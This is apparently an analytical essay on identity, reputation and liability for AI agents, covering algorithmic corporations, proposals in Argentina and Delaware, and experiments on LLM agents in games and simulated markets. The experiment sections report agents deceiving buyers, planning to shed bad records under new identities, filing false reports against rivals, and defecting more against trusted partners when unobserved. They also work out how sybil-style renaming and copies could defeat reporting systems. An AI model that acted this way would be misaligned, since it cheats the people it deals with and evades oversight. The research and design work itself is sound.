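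A thought experiment about identical twins shows why the law has to consider goals when deciding whom to punish. Suppose Anna gets the blame whenever she or her twin, Betty, misbehaves. If Betty cares only about herself, punishing Anna won't deter her, so the law must treat them as two agents. But suppose both twins are satisfied as long as one of them gets what she wants. Anna will then confess to Betty's offences and give Betty her property so the courts can't take it. In that case, the law has to treat them as one agent and punish both. Copies of an AI could be like either pair of twins, and an outsider can't tell which from their names or weights.

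### How an algorithmic corporation would work

Arbel and colleagues would leave this sorting to the agents, through a new kind of company that humans would own and AIs would run, which they call an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. An A-corp could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its owners would have to disclose who they were, and any change of ownership would take effect only once publicly recorded. These rules would provide thin identity and let customers see when a company had been sold, which Tadelis's customers couldn't.

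An AI manager would hold the company's master key and could issue limited permissions to other agents. One instance might be allowed to look for a supplier but not to pay, and another to spend up to $100. Every action would need a digital signature to be valid, and banks and customers could check it without knowing which model or instance had acted. The law would treat anything signed with the company's keys as the company's own act, so the company couldn't blame a rogue subagent. The signatures would show who had authorised an action, but they wouldn't by themselves reveal that the owner had replaced the AI manager.

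The next step is meant to produce thick identity. An agent needs money and computing power to pursue any goal, and these would belong to the A-corp. A manager that gave the master key to an agent with different goals could lose these resources. It would therefore give wide powers only to agents whose goals it was confident it shared, and narrow, temporary powers to the rest. The A-corp would come to act as if it had one set of goals, and a court could influence all the agents in it by taking its assets.

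This reasoning works best for an agent with long-term plans. As in the last-round problem, an agent whose only task ends on Friday has no use for the company's money afterwards, and may risk all of it for a better result. The threat of losing assets is also weaker if agents can get resources elsewhere. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) warn that an agent shut out of ordinary finance could turn to cryptocurrency, which has no built-in identity checks.

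A manager may also misjudge which agents share its goals. Arbel and colleagues suggest that it could infer an exact copy's goals by examining its own. They recognise that a different prompt can change a copy's goals, and Cahyono's results suggest that different memories can too. A manager that hired a new instance of its own model would therefore still have to find out how that instance behaved.

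Arbel and colleagues expect selection to correct such mistakes. A company whose agents pursue conflicting goals will waste its assets, run out of computing power and disappear, so the survivors will tend to be coherent. But this takes time, and some of the failures will hurt customers. Selection also favours companies that make money, whether or not they are honest. A coherent A-corp that cheats will survive unless it is caught often enough to make cheating unprofitable.

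The mechanism also requires new names to cost money. If registering an A-corp were nearly free, an owner could run a dishonest one, withdraw its assets and start another. Arbel and colleagues expect the cost of registering and funding each company to discourage owners from creating huge numbers of them. How well that works depends on how much money the law requires an owner to put into each one.

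### Who pays when the company can't

Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, under which owners can lose what they invested in the company but normally not their other property. This can make a company careless. Suppose an A-corp with assets of $50,000 can save $10,000 by skipping a safety check, at a 5% risk of causing $1 million in damage. The expected damage is $50,000, so the check is worth doing. But the company can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss is only about $2,500, and it gains by skipping the check.

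Arbel and colleagues have two main replies. The first is that courts can already make owners pay when they give a company too little capital, use it for fraud or order the wrongdoing themselves. The second is that making owners pay for harm they could not have prevented would deter nobody. The second reply leaves out that owners decide whether to let an agent do risky work and how much money to put behind it. Arbel and colleagues do say they would accept wider or even unlimited liability if experience showed a need for it.

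Hadfield and colleagues are more cautious. They see a risk that people will escape liability by passing it to an agent, and note that existing law can hold people and companies responsible without giving agents legal status.

Two governments have proposed related plans that treat owners' liability quite differently. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, sent the Senate a bill for AI-operated companies in May 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* that each company would need a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability. That liability would give the promoter a strong reason to monitor the agents. Experts quoted in ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) warned that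 the plan would make Argentina a laboratory of artificial impunity. The bill had not become law by late September.

Delaware, the legal home of more than two thirds of Fortune 500 companies, is considering a new legal entity called an "Artificial Intelligence Company". Stan (2026) reports in *Delaware AIC* that it could sign contracts, own property and be sued, at first only within a state-supervised pilot. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, published in Fortune in July, Nay, who runs the company Norm Ai, and Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, argue that a legal form gives victims a defined target for their claims (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026). But the lawyer who led the drafting told Spotlight Delaware that it also seeks to protect owners from liability for what the AI does. If the company has no money, victims would gain little from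 being able to sue it.

The draft, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would need the votes of three fifths of the members of each house of the state legislature. In October the chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, James Comer, asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Nobody had introduced the bill by 19 November, according to Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026). The draft would also exempt many records submitted to state regulators from Delaware's freedom of information law, which could leave customers with little evidence for judging a company's name.

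## Do language-model agents respond to reputation, and do they exploit fresh starts?

A reputation record supports norms only if other agents notice it and its holder tries to protect it. Experimenters have begun to test this by having language models play cooperation games and trade in small simulated markets. Some experiments measured how an agent treats partners with different records, and some measured whether it behaves better when its own record is at stake. One also let agents start again with a clean record.

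### Records helped less than a familiar partner

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of getting models to cooperate. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B, the older GPT-4o, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning, which it counted as two models. It prompted each model to maximise its own points.

The models played the prisoner's dilemma and three other games. In the trust game, one player can invest and the other can share the returns or keep them. In the public goods game, three players each decide whether to contribute to a common pot. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5, and the one who names the lower price gains at the other's expense.

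When the models played a game only once, nearly all of them defected nearly every time. GPT-4o was the exception, cooperating about half the time, though only about 20% of the time in the public goods game.

Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules. In one version, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and saw what everyone had done in the last three. In another, players changed partners every round but could see each new partner's last three rounds. A longer version of this record also showed what the partner's earlier partners had done before.

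Two further versions needed no record. In one, players could let a mediator move for them under a published rule, such as cooperating only if every player had used the mediator. In the other, they could sign a contract that attached payments to each action. The models proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them.

The table shows the percentage of the possible gain from cooperation that the models achieved, from 0% if everyone defects to 100% if everyone cooperates. The figures for the separate games are average payoffs converted to this scale.

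| | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single game | 10% | 9% | 3% | 6% | 7% |
| Same partners again | 77% | 89% | 33% | 36% | 59% |
| New partners with a record | 41% | 67% | 17% | 4% | 32% |
| New partners with a longer record | 36% | 43% | 10% | 2% | 23% |
| Mediator | 83% | 81% | 47% | 67% | 70% |
| Contract | 84% | 78% | 88% | 71% | 80% |

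Reputation records were about half as effective as repeated play with the same partners, and they had no effect in the traveller's dilemma. Tewolde and colleagues prove that the chance of another round was high enough to sustain full cooperation in all four games, so the models had an incentive to cooperate but failed to act on it.

Two other results conflict with the theory. The models cooperated less when they had the longer record, although it lets a player tell a justified defection from an unprovoked one and so should have helped. They also did worse in the prisoner's dilemma with the shorter record as the chance of another round rose, although a longer future should make a good record more valuable. They achieved 54% of the possible gain when that chance was 70%, 41% when it was 80%, and 32% when it was 90%. This may be because longer games contain more rounds after cooperation has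 broken down. The pattern was less regular with the longer record, and all these figures come from only three repetitions.

When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which users switch to the models with the highest payoffs, the gain from repeated play also rose, from 59% to 99%, as models that cooperated only with cooperative partners displaced the rest. They couldn't do this calculation for reputation, because a model's result there depends on a whole changing group rather than a single match. So it is unclear whether competition among models would strengthen the weak response to records or weaken it further.

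### Agents that choose their partners

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes RepuNet, a system in which agents can choose their partners, unlike the players in these games. After an encounter, an agent writes a short description of its partner and scores the partner between −1 and 1. It can share its opinion with other agents as gossip, and it decides whether to stay in contact with the partner.

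Ren and colleagues tested RepuNet in a prisoner's dilemma, a game about contributing to a shared resource, and an investment game. Cooperation lasted in all three games with RepuNet, but without it agents exploited one another until cooperation collapsed. Under RepuNet, agents with good reputations formed close clusters and cut off those who exploited others. Removing any one part of the system reduced cooperation, and in some cases cooperation collapsed completely.

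Hirshleifer and Rasmusen modelled this kind of expulsion, and they too assumed that the group can recognise an expelled member. RepuNet attaches each reputation to an agent's ID and name, which stay fixed. An expelled agent that returned under a new name would lose its contacts as well as its bad score, so its prospects would depend on how readily the others dealt with strangers.

Ren and colleagues found that, unlike people, the agents preferred to pass on praise rather than complaints when they gossiped. This could affect whether an agent gains by taking a new name. A new name is a handicap if agents deal only with those they have heard praised, but it is as good as a clean record if they avoid only those they have heard complaints about.

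### Strangers treated better than cooperators

Tewolde and colleagues found that when partners changed every round, models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history yet. But the models did punish partners who had just defected, defecting against them 80% to 100% of the time.

Paying dues works the other way round, since newcomers must do worse than veterans in good standing. The prisoner's dilemma in CoopEval is the one used in earlier sections with one point added to every payoff, so it is possible to work out how large the difference has to be. Suppose others cooperate with probability *x* when a partner has a blank record and with probability *y* when the partner has a good one. In the original payoffs, an agent that defects and changes its name every round gets 2 if the partner cooperates and 0 otherwise, so it averages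 2*x*. An agent that keeps its name and always cooperates gets 1 or −1, and averages 2*y* − 1. If agents stay for a long time, honesty pays at least as well as whitewashing when

*y* ≥ *x* + 1/2.

Friedman and Resnick's rule only just meets this condition when hardly anyone leaves. Veterans always cooperate with one another and cooperate with newcomers half the time, so *y* is 1 and *x* is 1/2.

In CoopEval, agents cooperated with a larger share of strangers (*x*) than of partners with good records (*y*). If, for example, those shares were 60% and 50%, a whitewasher, which cheats and then takes a new identity, would average a payoff of 1.2, and an honest agent that kept its identity would average 0. Even an agent that never cheated would benefit from discarding its good record, because it would average 0.2 by always appearing as a stranger.

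However, this doesn't show that the models prefer newcomers, because partners without a history appeared only in the first round, when everybody was new. The models may have grown less cooperative as the game went on, whatever their partners had done. They never met a single newcomer among veterans, which is the situation a whitewasher would exploit. The models also weren't generous to strangers in every game. In the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, all but the Gemini models free-rode or undercut the others at least half the time.

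### Reading a score and protecting one's own

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, varied the partner's record directly. They used five small open models, three trained to reason step by step (Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Olmo-3-7B-Think) and two ordinary instruction-tuned models (Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B). Each model played single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against strangers with public scores from −5 to 5 and a matching list of recent moves. The researchers told the model in half of these rounds that its own move would go on its public record, and in the other half that the move was anonymous.

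| | Reasoning models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cooperation with high scorers (3 to 5) compared with low scorers (−5 to −3) | 53 points | 37 points |
| Extra cooperation when the model's own move goes on record | 12 points | 4 points |
| Cooperation with a stranger who has no record | 60% | 20% |

The models reacted much more strongly to other players' records than to the prospect of changing their own. In this experiment, reputation did more to help agents decide whom to trust than to deter them from defecting. But the test of deterrence was weak, because no further round followed in which a bad move could hurt the model. The 12 points therefore measure a response to being told about an audience. When nobody was watching, the reasoning models sometimes defected more against partners with the highest score than against those one point lower. Jung and colleagues suggest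 that the models were exploiting highly trustworthy partners once their own reputation was no longer at stake.

At least among the reasoning models, the treatment of strangers would encourage whitewashing. These models cooperated with strangers 60% of the time but with low scorers at most 47% of the time, because cooperation with high scorers can't exceed 100% and the gap between high and low scorers was 53 points. A low scorer could therefore have gained by dropping its name.

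In this game, two cooperating players get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5. The reasoning models cooperated with partners without a record 60% of the time, so an agent that always defected under fresh names would average 3.4 against them (0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1). An honest agent could get at most 3, even if everyone always cooperated with it. The instruction-tuned models cooperated with partners without a record only 20% of the time, so the defector would average 1.8 against them. An honest agent would do better than that if its partners cooperated more than 60% of the time. Both cooperation rates are rough, because the set of 1,010 trials contained only ten without a record.

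A single sentence in the prompt can also change how much a model considers the future. In a separate test, Jung and colleagues had models play 30 rounds against programmed opponents, some generous and some exploitative. Qwen3-8B cooperated 53 points more with the generous ones. When the prompt included a reminder that the best move in one round may not give the highest total score, the gap rose to 80 points. The reminder had no real effect on Llama. An operator could therefore make some agents more or less sensitive to their reputation by rewording their instructions, and outsiders would see only the resulting behavior.

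### Sellers who could start again

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market in which sellers could discard their ratings. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. A good product cost $4 to make and sold for $8, while a poor one cost $2 and sold for $3, so passing off a poor product as a good one raised the seller's profit from $4 to $6. Buyers learned the quality only after paying, and could then give the seller a thumbs up or down for later buyers to see.

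In every round, Lei and colleagues asked each seller how it would respond to five opportunities to exploit the rating system. They kept these interviews out of the sellers' memory so that the questions wouldn't affect the trading.

| Opportunity | Sellers who said they would take it |
|---|---|
| Sell poor goods in the last round | 100% |
| Return under a new identity after many bad reviews | 63.4% |
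| Sell poor goods at the start, before buyers know the sellers | 43.4% |
| Cut prices to build up a good reputation quickly | 23.2% |
| Cheat while new ratings are still invisible | 16.2% |

The 63.4% figure measures what sellers said they would do in an imagined situation. All sellers, including any with spotless ratings, were told that past fraud had earned them many bad reviews and that they could hardly find buyers. They then chose between starting over with a clean record and trying to recover under the old one.

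From a certain round onward, sellers could also refresh their reputation and re-enter the market, and they did so 10.6 times per run, or about once per seller. The prompt allowed only one action per round, so a seller who re-entered apparently gave up that round's sales. Sellers gained nothing by re-entering, because buyers had enough money to buy everything on offer and every product sold whatever the seller's rating.

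GPT-4o therefore used a fresh start even when it brought no benefit. The prompt had said that a higher rating might attract more buyers, which may have led the sellers to re-enter. They may also have tried the action because it was on the list. We can't tell from the count whether the sellers who re-entered were the ones with bad ratings, so it is weak evidence of deliberate whitewashing.

GPT-4o is also an old model, from May 2024. Tewolde and colleagues found that it cooperated about half the time in most single games, where newer models almost always defected. A newer model might exploit re-entry more, or it might infer that ratings made no difference and not use it.

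### Deposits on single sales

Lei and colleagues then let sellers back their claims with a warrant, a deposit that they forfeited if the claim proved false. The deposit for claiming that a product was good was $8. A buyer who received a poor product instead could pay $1 to challenge the seller and collect the deposit. A seller caught this way lost $2 on the sale, while an honest sale of a good product earned $4.

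| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Products sold | 357 | 462 |
| Poor products sold as good | 46 | 14 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

A warrant penalises the seller through the sale itself, so the seller can't avoid the penalty by taking a new name. But warrants were optional, and since everything sold anyway, a dishonest seller could have left the warrant off and kept the full $6. Deception still fell, which the financial incentive alone can't explain. The sellers may have reasoned differently because buyers could challenge their claims, or the prompt's description of the penalties may have steered them towards honesty.

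The effect also depended on the kind of financial trouble sellers faced. In further runs, sellers could talk to one another and received a message about such trouble. Warrants reduced deceptive sales from 7.4 per run to none when the message described rising platform fees, and from 9.6 to 1 when it described debts. When it described rivals cutting their prices, sellers made 9.8 deceptive sales per run without warrants and 8 with them, a difference too small to mean much with only five runs of each kind. Lei and colleagues counted re-entries only in the market without warrants, so their results don't show whether deposits made sellers less inclined to change names.

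### False reports against competitors

A community can also enforce its norms by letting members report offenders. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested this in three simulated settings where agents marketed products on social media, competed as chatbot services, or fished in a shared lake. Half of the agents were meant to follow the rules and half to be bad actors. In some runs, Ye and Steinhardt created the bad actors by fine-tuning models on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations. In others, they prompted the bad actors to win at all costs, sometimes adding hints about misusing the reports.

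The simplest rule permanently removed any agent that another agent reported. The fine-tuned bad actors broke the norms more often, and in the marketing and chatbot settings they also filed false reports against competitors, though nobody had trained them to. The rule removed well-behaved agents almost as fast as the others. In the fishing setting, the same models mostly filed accurate reports. An agent there benefits from removing rivals who overfish, whereas in the other two settings it benefits from removing any rival.

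Ye and Steinhardt then tried four improvements. The first had a small language model check each report before removing anyone. The second also removed reporters whose reports failed the check. The third gave each reporter a reliability estimate,

(2 + *v*)/(3 + *v* + *f*),

where *v* is the number of its reports that the check confirmed and *f* the number that it rejected. A new agent starts at 2/3. The system checks a suspect only when the reliabilities of its accusers add up to at least 2/3, so one report from a new agent is enough, but agents with a history of false reports need support from others.

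The fourth rule made each false report count for more than the last, by replacing *f* with *k*(1 + 2 + … + *f*). With *k* = 3, a reporter's score falls from 0.67 to 0.33 after one false report, 0.17 after two and 0.10 after three. Under the third rule, it would still be 0.33 after three. The escalating penalty is meant to stop agents from offsetting false reports with a steady supply of accurate ones.

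The table compares how many violators each rule removed with how many compliant agents it removed. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random, and higher scores are better. The first three columns are for the fine-tuned bad actors, and the last shows the lowest score across all 12 combinations of setting and type of bad actor.

| Rule | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing | Lowest of 12 |
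|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Check reports first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Also remove false reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| Reliability estimate | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| Escalating penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

Removing false reporters worked very well against bad actors prompted to abuse the system, scoring 6.83 in one chatbot setting. But it removed honest agents for a single mistake and did worse than chance against the fine-tuned chatbots. Escalating penalties came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations, so they are the safer choice for a platform that doesn't know what kind of bad actor to expect.

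### If offenders can return unmarked

Ye and Steinhardt's two penalties, removal and lower reliability, apply to an identifier. They simulated a fixed group of agents and left changing populations to future work. If a removed agent could return immediately under a new name, it would lose little more than its place in the current round. Halpern, Kash and Logan raise the same problem with fines, which may be impossible to collect when agents can leave a system and rejoin under another identity.

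Free renaming would also undo the escalating penalties. With *k* = 3, it takes seven reporters with three false reports each to trigger a check. But if one agent files those three reports under three fresh names, each report triggers a check by itself. Each name has then filed only one false report, so the penalty never escalates.

A false report would still have to pass the check before it led to a removal. But a checker sometimes makes mistakes, and an attacker with free names can keep trying. Suppose the checker wrongly confirms 5% of false reports and its errors are independent. An attacker who files 20 false reports under 20 names then has a 64% chance of getting a compliant competitor removed. The platform would also have to pay for every check.

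One fix is to trust new reporters less. If they started at 1/3, two of them would have to accuse the same agent before the system checked it. This would be another form of dues, because honest newcomers' accurate reports would be ignored until someone else confirmed them. It would slow down an agent that used one new name after another, but not one that could run copies of itself, because two copies could file the two reports together. Enough copies could reach the threshold at any starting value above zero.

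None of these five experiments tested such attacks. In three, agents kept their names. Jung and colleagues used single rounds, so agents had no lasting record to escape. Lei and colleagues let agents change their names, but in a market where a bad rating carried no penalty. No agent in any of the experiments could copy itself, either to share its record with the copies or to have them vouch for it.

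A direct test could extend Tewolde and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma. One group of models would keep fixed names, a second could change names for free, and a third would have to pay for each change, much as Kamei let people hide their numbers for free or for a fee. New players would have to join throughout the game, so that an offender who changed names could pass for one of them. The experimenters could measure whether models treat players with good records enough better than players with blank ones to make honesty the better strategy, which in this game requires a difference of 50 percentage points. In another version, some players would control several accounts at once, and the others wouldn't know which players these were.

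## Can fees, deposits or checks on the agent replace a lasting name?

The simplest way to discourage name changes is to charge for new names. Friedman and Resnick describe an entry fee as an explicit form of dues. In their prisoner's dilemma, a cheat gains 1 and is still in the game for the next round with probability 1 − *a*, where *a* is the share of players who leave after each round. If a new name costs *F*, cheating and renaming doesn't pay as long as

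*F* ≥ 1/(1 − *a*).

If a tenth of the players leave each round, the fee has to be at least 1.11, compared with the 10 an honest player earns over an average stay. With that fee, veterans can trust newcomers from the start. Dues destroy some welfare every time a veteran collects them, whereas a fee only moves money from one person to another. A long registration process would also discourage players from taking new names, but nobody gains the time that applicants lose.

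Friedman and Resnick consider dividing each round's fees among everyone who played in the previous round. Each player would then receive *aF* per round, which adds up to *F* over an average stay of 1/*a* rounds, so honest players would get their fee back on average. But someone who has lost interest might keep an account open just to collect these payments, and a software agent could do that with almost no effort. Players who expect to leave early won't recover their fee, so some of them may never join.

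The platform could avoid both problems by keeping the money or giving it to charity, but it would still have to choose one fee for people who value money very differently. In Friedman and Resnick's example, no single fee both admits the poor players and deters the wealthy ones from cheating. A tenth of the players leave each round, and paying one unit of money lowers a poor player's welfare by 1 but a wealthy player's by only 0.01. Deterring the wealthy player takes a fee of at least 111, which no poor player would pay because the whole game is worth at most 10 to them. A fee of 10 would lower the wealthy player's welfare by only 0.1, so cheating and renaming in every round would bring that player 1.9 a round instead of 1.

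Operators of AI agents probably differ at least as much in wealth. A fee per name also stays the same no matter how much business the name attracts or how many copies of an agent share it.

### Stakes need a judge

A stake is a deposit that its owner gets back unless someone establishes misconduct. It can grow with the amount of business the agent does, and an honest agent loses only the use of the money while the platform holds it. One advantage of fees, according to Friedman and Resnick, is that they don't require a central authority to decide who broke the rules.

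Deciding when to take an agent's stake can be difficult. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, compare six ways for agents to establish trust, including stakes, proofs, reputation and technical limits. They point out that if a platform takes stakes only for deliberate fraud, careless agents pay nothing for the harm they cause. If it also takes them for accidents, honest agents may stay away. Stakes also favour participants with money to spare, and they don't deter an attacker who is willing to lose the deposit to do damage. The contracts in CoopEval and the warrants in Lei and colleagues' market didn't require anyone to judge the agents' conduct, because the simulations recorded it.

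Hu and colleagues concede that large enough deposits could make Sybil attacks unprofitable, but they regard this as economic regulation that would leave the other weaknesses of agent reputation in place. A customer who only wants to avoid being cheated may not care whether deposits or reputation prevents it. The difference matters more for norms against conduct that no judge could prove, such as doing the minimum or being subtly misleading, because deposits can't enforce them.

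### A good name is also an opportunity to cheat

The discussion so far has treated the gain from cheating one customer as fixed. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) model a gain that grows with the agent's reputation. Reputation in their model has a level, the average score, and a depth, the amount of recent evidence behind that score. Both attract business, so an agent with excellent scores and a long record handles more of other people's money, and can steal more, than one with the same scores from a few deals.

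Let *v* be the value of the business that the agent handles in one period. An honest agent earns a share *f* of it in fees. A cheat can take a larger share *θ*, but loses its stake, which is a share *k* of the business, and has to pay a fixed cost *r* to re-enter the market. Tying up the stake costs an honest agent *c* per unit in each period. Ignoring the cost of doing the work well, an honest agent earns *fv* − *ckv* and a cheat gets *θv* − *kv* − *r*. Cheating therefore pays more in the current period when

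[*θ* − *f* − *k*(1 − *c*)]*v* > *r*.

Suppose that a cheat can take half of the business, the fee rate is 5% and re-entry costs 10. Without a stake, cheating pays more when 0.45*v* > 10, which means the agent handles more than about 22. With a stake of 40% and a 5% cost for tying up the money, the condition becomes 0.07*v* > 10, and the threshold rises to about 143. With a stake above about 47%, the coefficient of *v* is negative, so cheating never pays more, however much business the agent has.

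The formula holds only if every cheat loses the stake. If the judge catches only half of the cheats, the expected loss is half as large, and the threshold with a 40% stake falls from 143 to 37. A platform that can't reliably establish misconduct therefore gets much less from the same deposit.

### When a good name restrains and when it tempts

The one-period comparison leaves out future income. An honest agent earns fees from the same customers again in the next period, while a cheat returns as a newcomer with little business. How much this matters depends on *β*, the value today of one unit of income in the next period. Gatta and colleagues say that *β* is closer to 1 when customers arrive more often. *β* is effectively 0 for an agent whose operator will shut it down after one job.

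They get the clearest result for records that change very slowly. For each unit of business, a cheat takes *θ* − *k* once. An honest agent earns *f* − *ck* in every period, which is worth

(*f* − *ck*)/(1 − *β*)

today. If this second amount is larger, a good name restrains its holder, because the agent has more to lose the more business it has. If the first amount is larger, a good name tempts its holder, and each additional customer makes cheating more attractive.

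In the example without a stake, an agent that cheats gains 0.50 per unit of business. When *β* is 0.95, future fees are worth 1.00, so a good reputation gives the agent a reason to stay honest. When *β* is 0.8, those fees are worth only 0.25, so a good reputation gives it a reason to cheat. With a 40% stake and the same *β* of 0.8, cheating is worth 0.10 and honesty 0.15, so a good reputation is again a reason to stay honest.

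The table shows how much business an agent must have before cheating becomes profitable, assuming a newcomer's business is worth 1. The figures come from the formulas for the limiting case in which records don't change while the agent stays honest.

| Value today of 1 in the next period (*β*) | No stake | 40% stake |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (future ignored) | 22 | 143 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 249 |
| 0.8 | 39 | Never pays |
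| 0.95 | Never pays | Never pays |

These figures usually overstate how bad it is to start again, because they come from a limiting case in which a newcomer never builds up a record. Where agents can rebuild a record quickly, cheating becomes profitable at lower volumes. Gatta and colleagues also solved the full model numerically and found that the simple rule works well when records change slowly. When records change faster, a better reputation can make some agents more tempted to cheat and others less.

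The results also depend on the re-entry cost of 10. If re-entry were free and there were no stake, an agent with a *β* of 0.95 would cheat if it had less than 19 units of business. Agents with more would stay honest, so customers would have good reason to distrust newcomers. A re-entry cost of 0.45 would then be enough to keep everyone honest, because it only has to stop newcomers from cheating repeatedly. Where having a good name makes cheating more tempting, customers should instead worry about the most successful veterans.

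### What stakes cost honest agents

A cheat loses the stake once, but an honest agent pays to keep it tied up in every period. If that costs 4% of the stake per period and the discount factor *β* is 0.975, keeping one dollar on deposit indefinitely costs the equivalent of $1.60 today, more than losing the dollar. In that case, a larger stake can make cheating relatively more attractive to an agent with a lot of business.

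Gatta and colleagues prove that, in the limiting case, requiring a deposit never makes an honest agent cheat, provided the cost per unit of stake stays below the fee rate. They leave open what happens when the cost of a deposit consumes the whole fee. A platform could reduce that cost by paying interest on deposits.

Deposits can also make honest agents work less carefully. When Gatta and colleagues consider only agents that never cheat, a higher deposit never increases effort and can reduce it. The deposit makes additional business less profitable, so an agent has less reason to improve its reputation to win more. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest deposit that still prevents fraud. A platform that sets deposits higher than that may weaken the norm of doing good work.

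### A lasting name can protect a cheat

A market may not always benefit when cheats keep their names, because in the model a cheat with a well-developed record loses less by keeping a damaged name than by starting again. Suppose an agent's score and record depth are both 0.9 on scales from 0 to 1, and new feedback counts for 5% of the score. One fraud with the worst possible rating lowers the score to 0.855 and leaves the long record intact. With the demand function that Gatta and colleagues use in their simulations, the agent loses only about 2% of its business. It would lose 99% if it had to start again with a score and depth of 0.01.

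Gatta and colleagues prove this effect on temptation when the value of future business is fixed, and their simulations generally show the same effect when that value can vary. A lasting identifier therefore deters serious fraud only if fraud lowers the rating sharply, and a rating averaged over thousands of satisfied customers barely moves.

### Escrow pays whatever the evaluator approves

Some safeguards limit how much a cheat can take, so customers need to know less about who they are dealing with. In escrow, a third party or a program holds the buyer's money until someone approves the work. This stops the seller from disappearing with the money and the buyer from taking the work and refusing to pay. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of security in agent commerce, describes ERC-8183, a proposed Ethereum standard for such jobs. Each job has a client who pays, a provider who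 does the work and an evaluator who decides whether to release the money. The standard's designers reported that agents on one platform had paid each other more than $3 million without escrow or verification, though nobody had audited that figure.

Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in another review titled *SoK*, tested what this kind of escrow verifies. The providers had to compute a document's digital fingerprint, so a program could check the answer exactly. Three versions of the escrow handled the same 12 bad and 16 good submissions.

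| Who decides | Bad work paid for | Good work paid for |
|---|---|---|
| A designated evaluator | 12 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
| A designated evaluator bound by an automatic check | 0 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
| An automatic check that the provider can start | 0 of 12 | 16 of 16 |

The first escrow worked as designed. It verified that the right account had approved the job and then paid. The automatic check prevented payment for bad work, but an evaluator who did nothing could still leave a good provider unpaid, because the client gets the money back after the deadline. Letting the provider start the check solved that problem too, if the provider did so in time. Sun and colleagues chose these cases to expose failures, so the numbers don't show how often evaluators go wrong in practice.

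Most work is harder to check than a fingerprint. Sun and colleagues also asked language models to judge answers to 120 requests. People had already rated the answers for helpfulness, and 48 met the chosen standard. The smallest of three Qwen3.5 models approved 57 of the 72 poor answers and failed to approve 4 of the 48 good ones. The largest approved only 19 poor answers but failed to approve 19 good ones. The escrow followed every decision the researchers fed it from these and other models.

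Adding evaluators helps less if they make the same mistakes. Sun and colleagues give the effective number of independent evaluators as

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*),

where *n* is the actual number and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.3, seven evaluators are worth only 2.5 independent ones, and no committee can be worth more than about 3.3. Evaluators that run on the same model may well be correlated in this way.

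An evaluator can also take a bribe. If it has no deposit, a false approval costs it at most its future business, which may be worth almost nothing to an agent with a fresh name. Sun and colleagues therefore consider a committee whose members each post a stake *b*. If a cheat who stands to gain *g* has to bribe *t* of them, and each false vote leads to the loss of the stake with probability *q*, direct bribery doesn't pay when

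*b* > *g*/(*tq*).

If bribing three evaluators gains $1,000 and each has a 10% chance of losing the stake, each has to deposit more than $3,333 to make the bribery unprofitable. If the work is so subjective that nobody can prove a vote was false, that chance is 0 and no deposit is large enough. The market then has to rely on the evaluators' reputations, which brings back the problem escrow was supposed to solve for providers.

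Even a perfect evaluator only enforces the terms that the client and provider agreed on. If a client hires an agent to write fake reviews and the agent delivers them, the escrow should pay under those terms. The evaluator also can't do anything about a provider that leaks the client's data a month after being paid. It protects the norm of keeping one's side of a bargain, but not norms that protect outsiders or apply after the job is over.

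### Exchange in small steps

The parties can do without an evaluator if they divide the exchange into parts small enough that neither gains much by disappearing. *Equilibrium Analysis of the Possibilities of Unenforced Exchange in Multiagent Systems* (Sandholm and Lesser, 1995) studied such exchanges. *Unenforced E-commerce transactions* (Sandholm, 1997) explains that the method suits parties who can't identify each other or go to court. It also lets software agents trade without being strictly tied to the people they represent.

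Suppose an agent does a $100 job in ten parts. Each part costs the agent $6 to produce and is worth $14 to the buyer, who pays $10 after receiving it. After the first part, the buyer could save $10 by disappearing but would lose a gain of $4 on each of the nine remaining parts, or $36 in total, so the buyer does better by paying. After the eighth part, only $8 of future gains remain, so the buyer does better by keeping the $10. An agent that foresees this won't deliver the eighth part, and by the same last-round reasoning as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the two may end up not trading at all.

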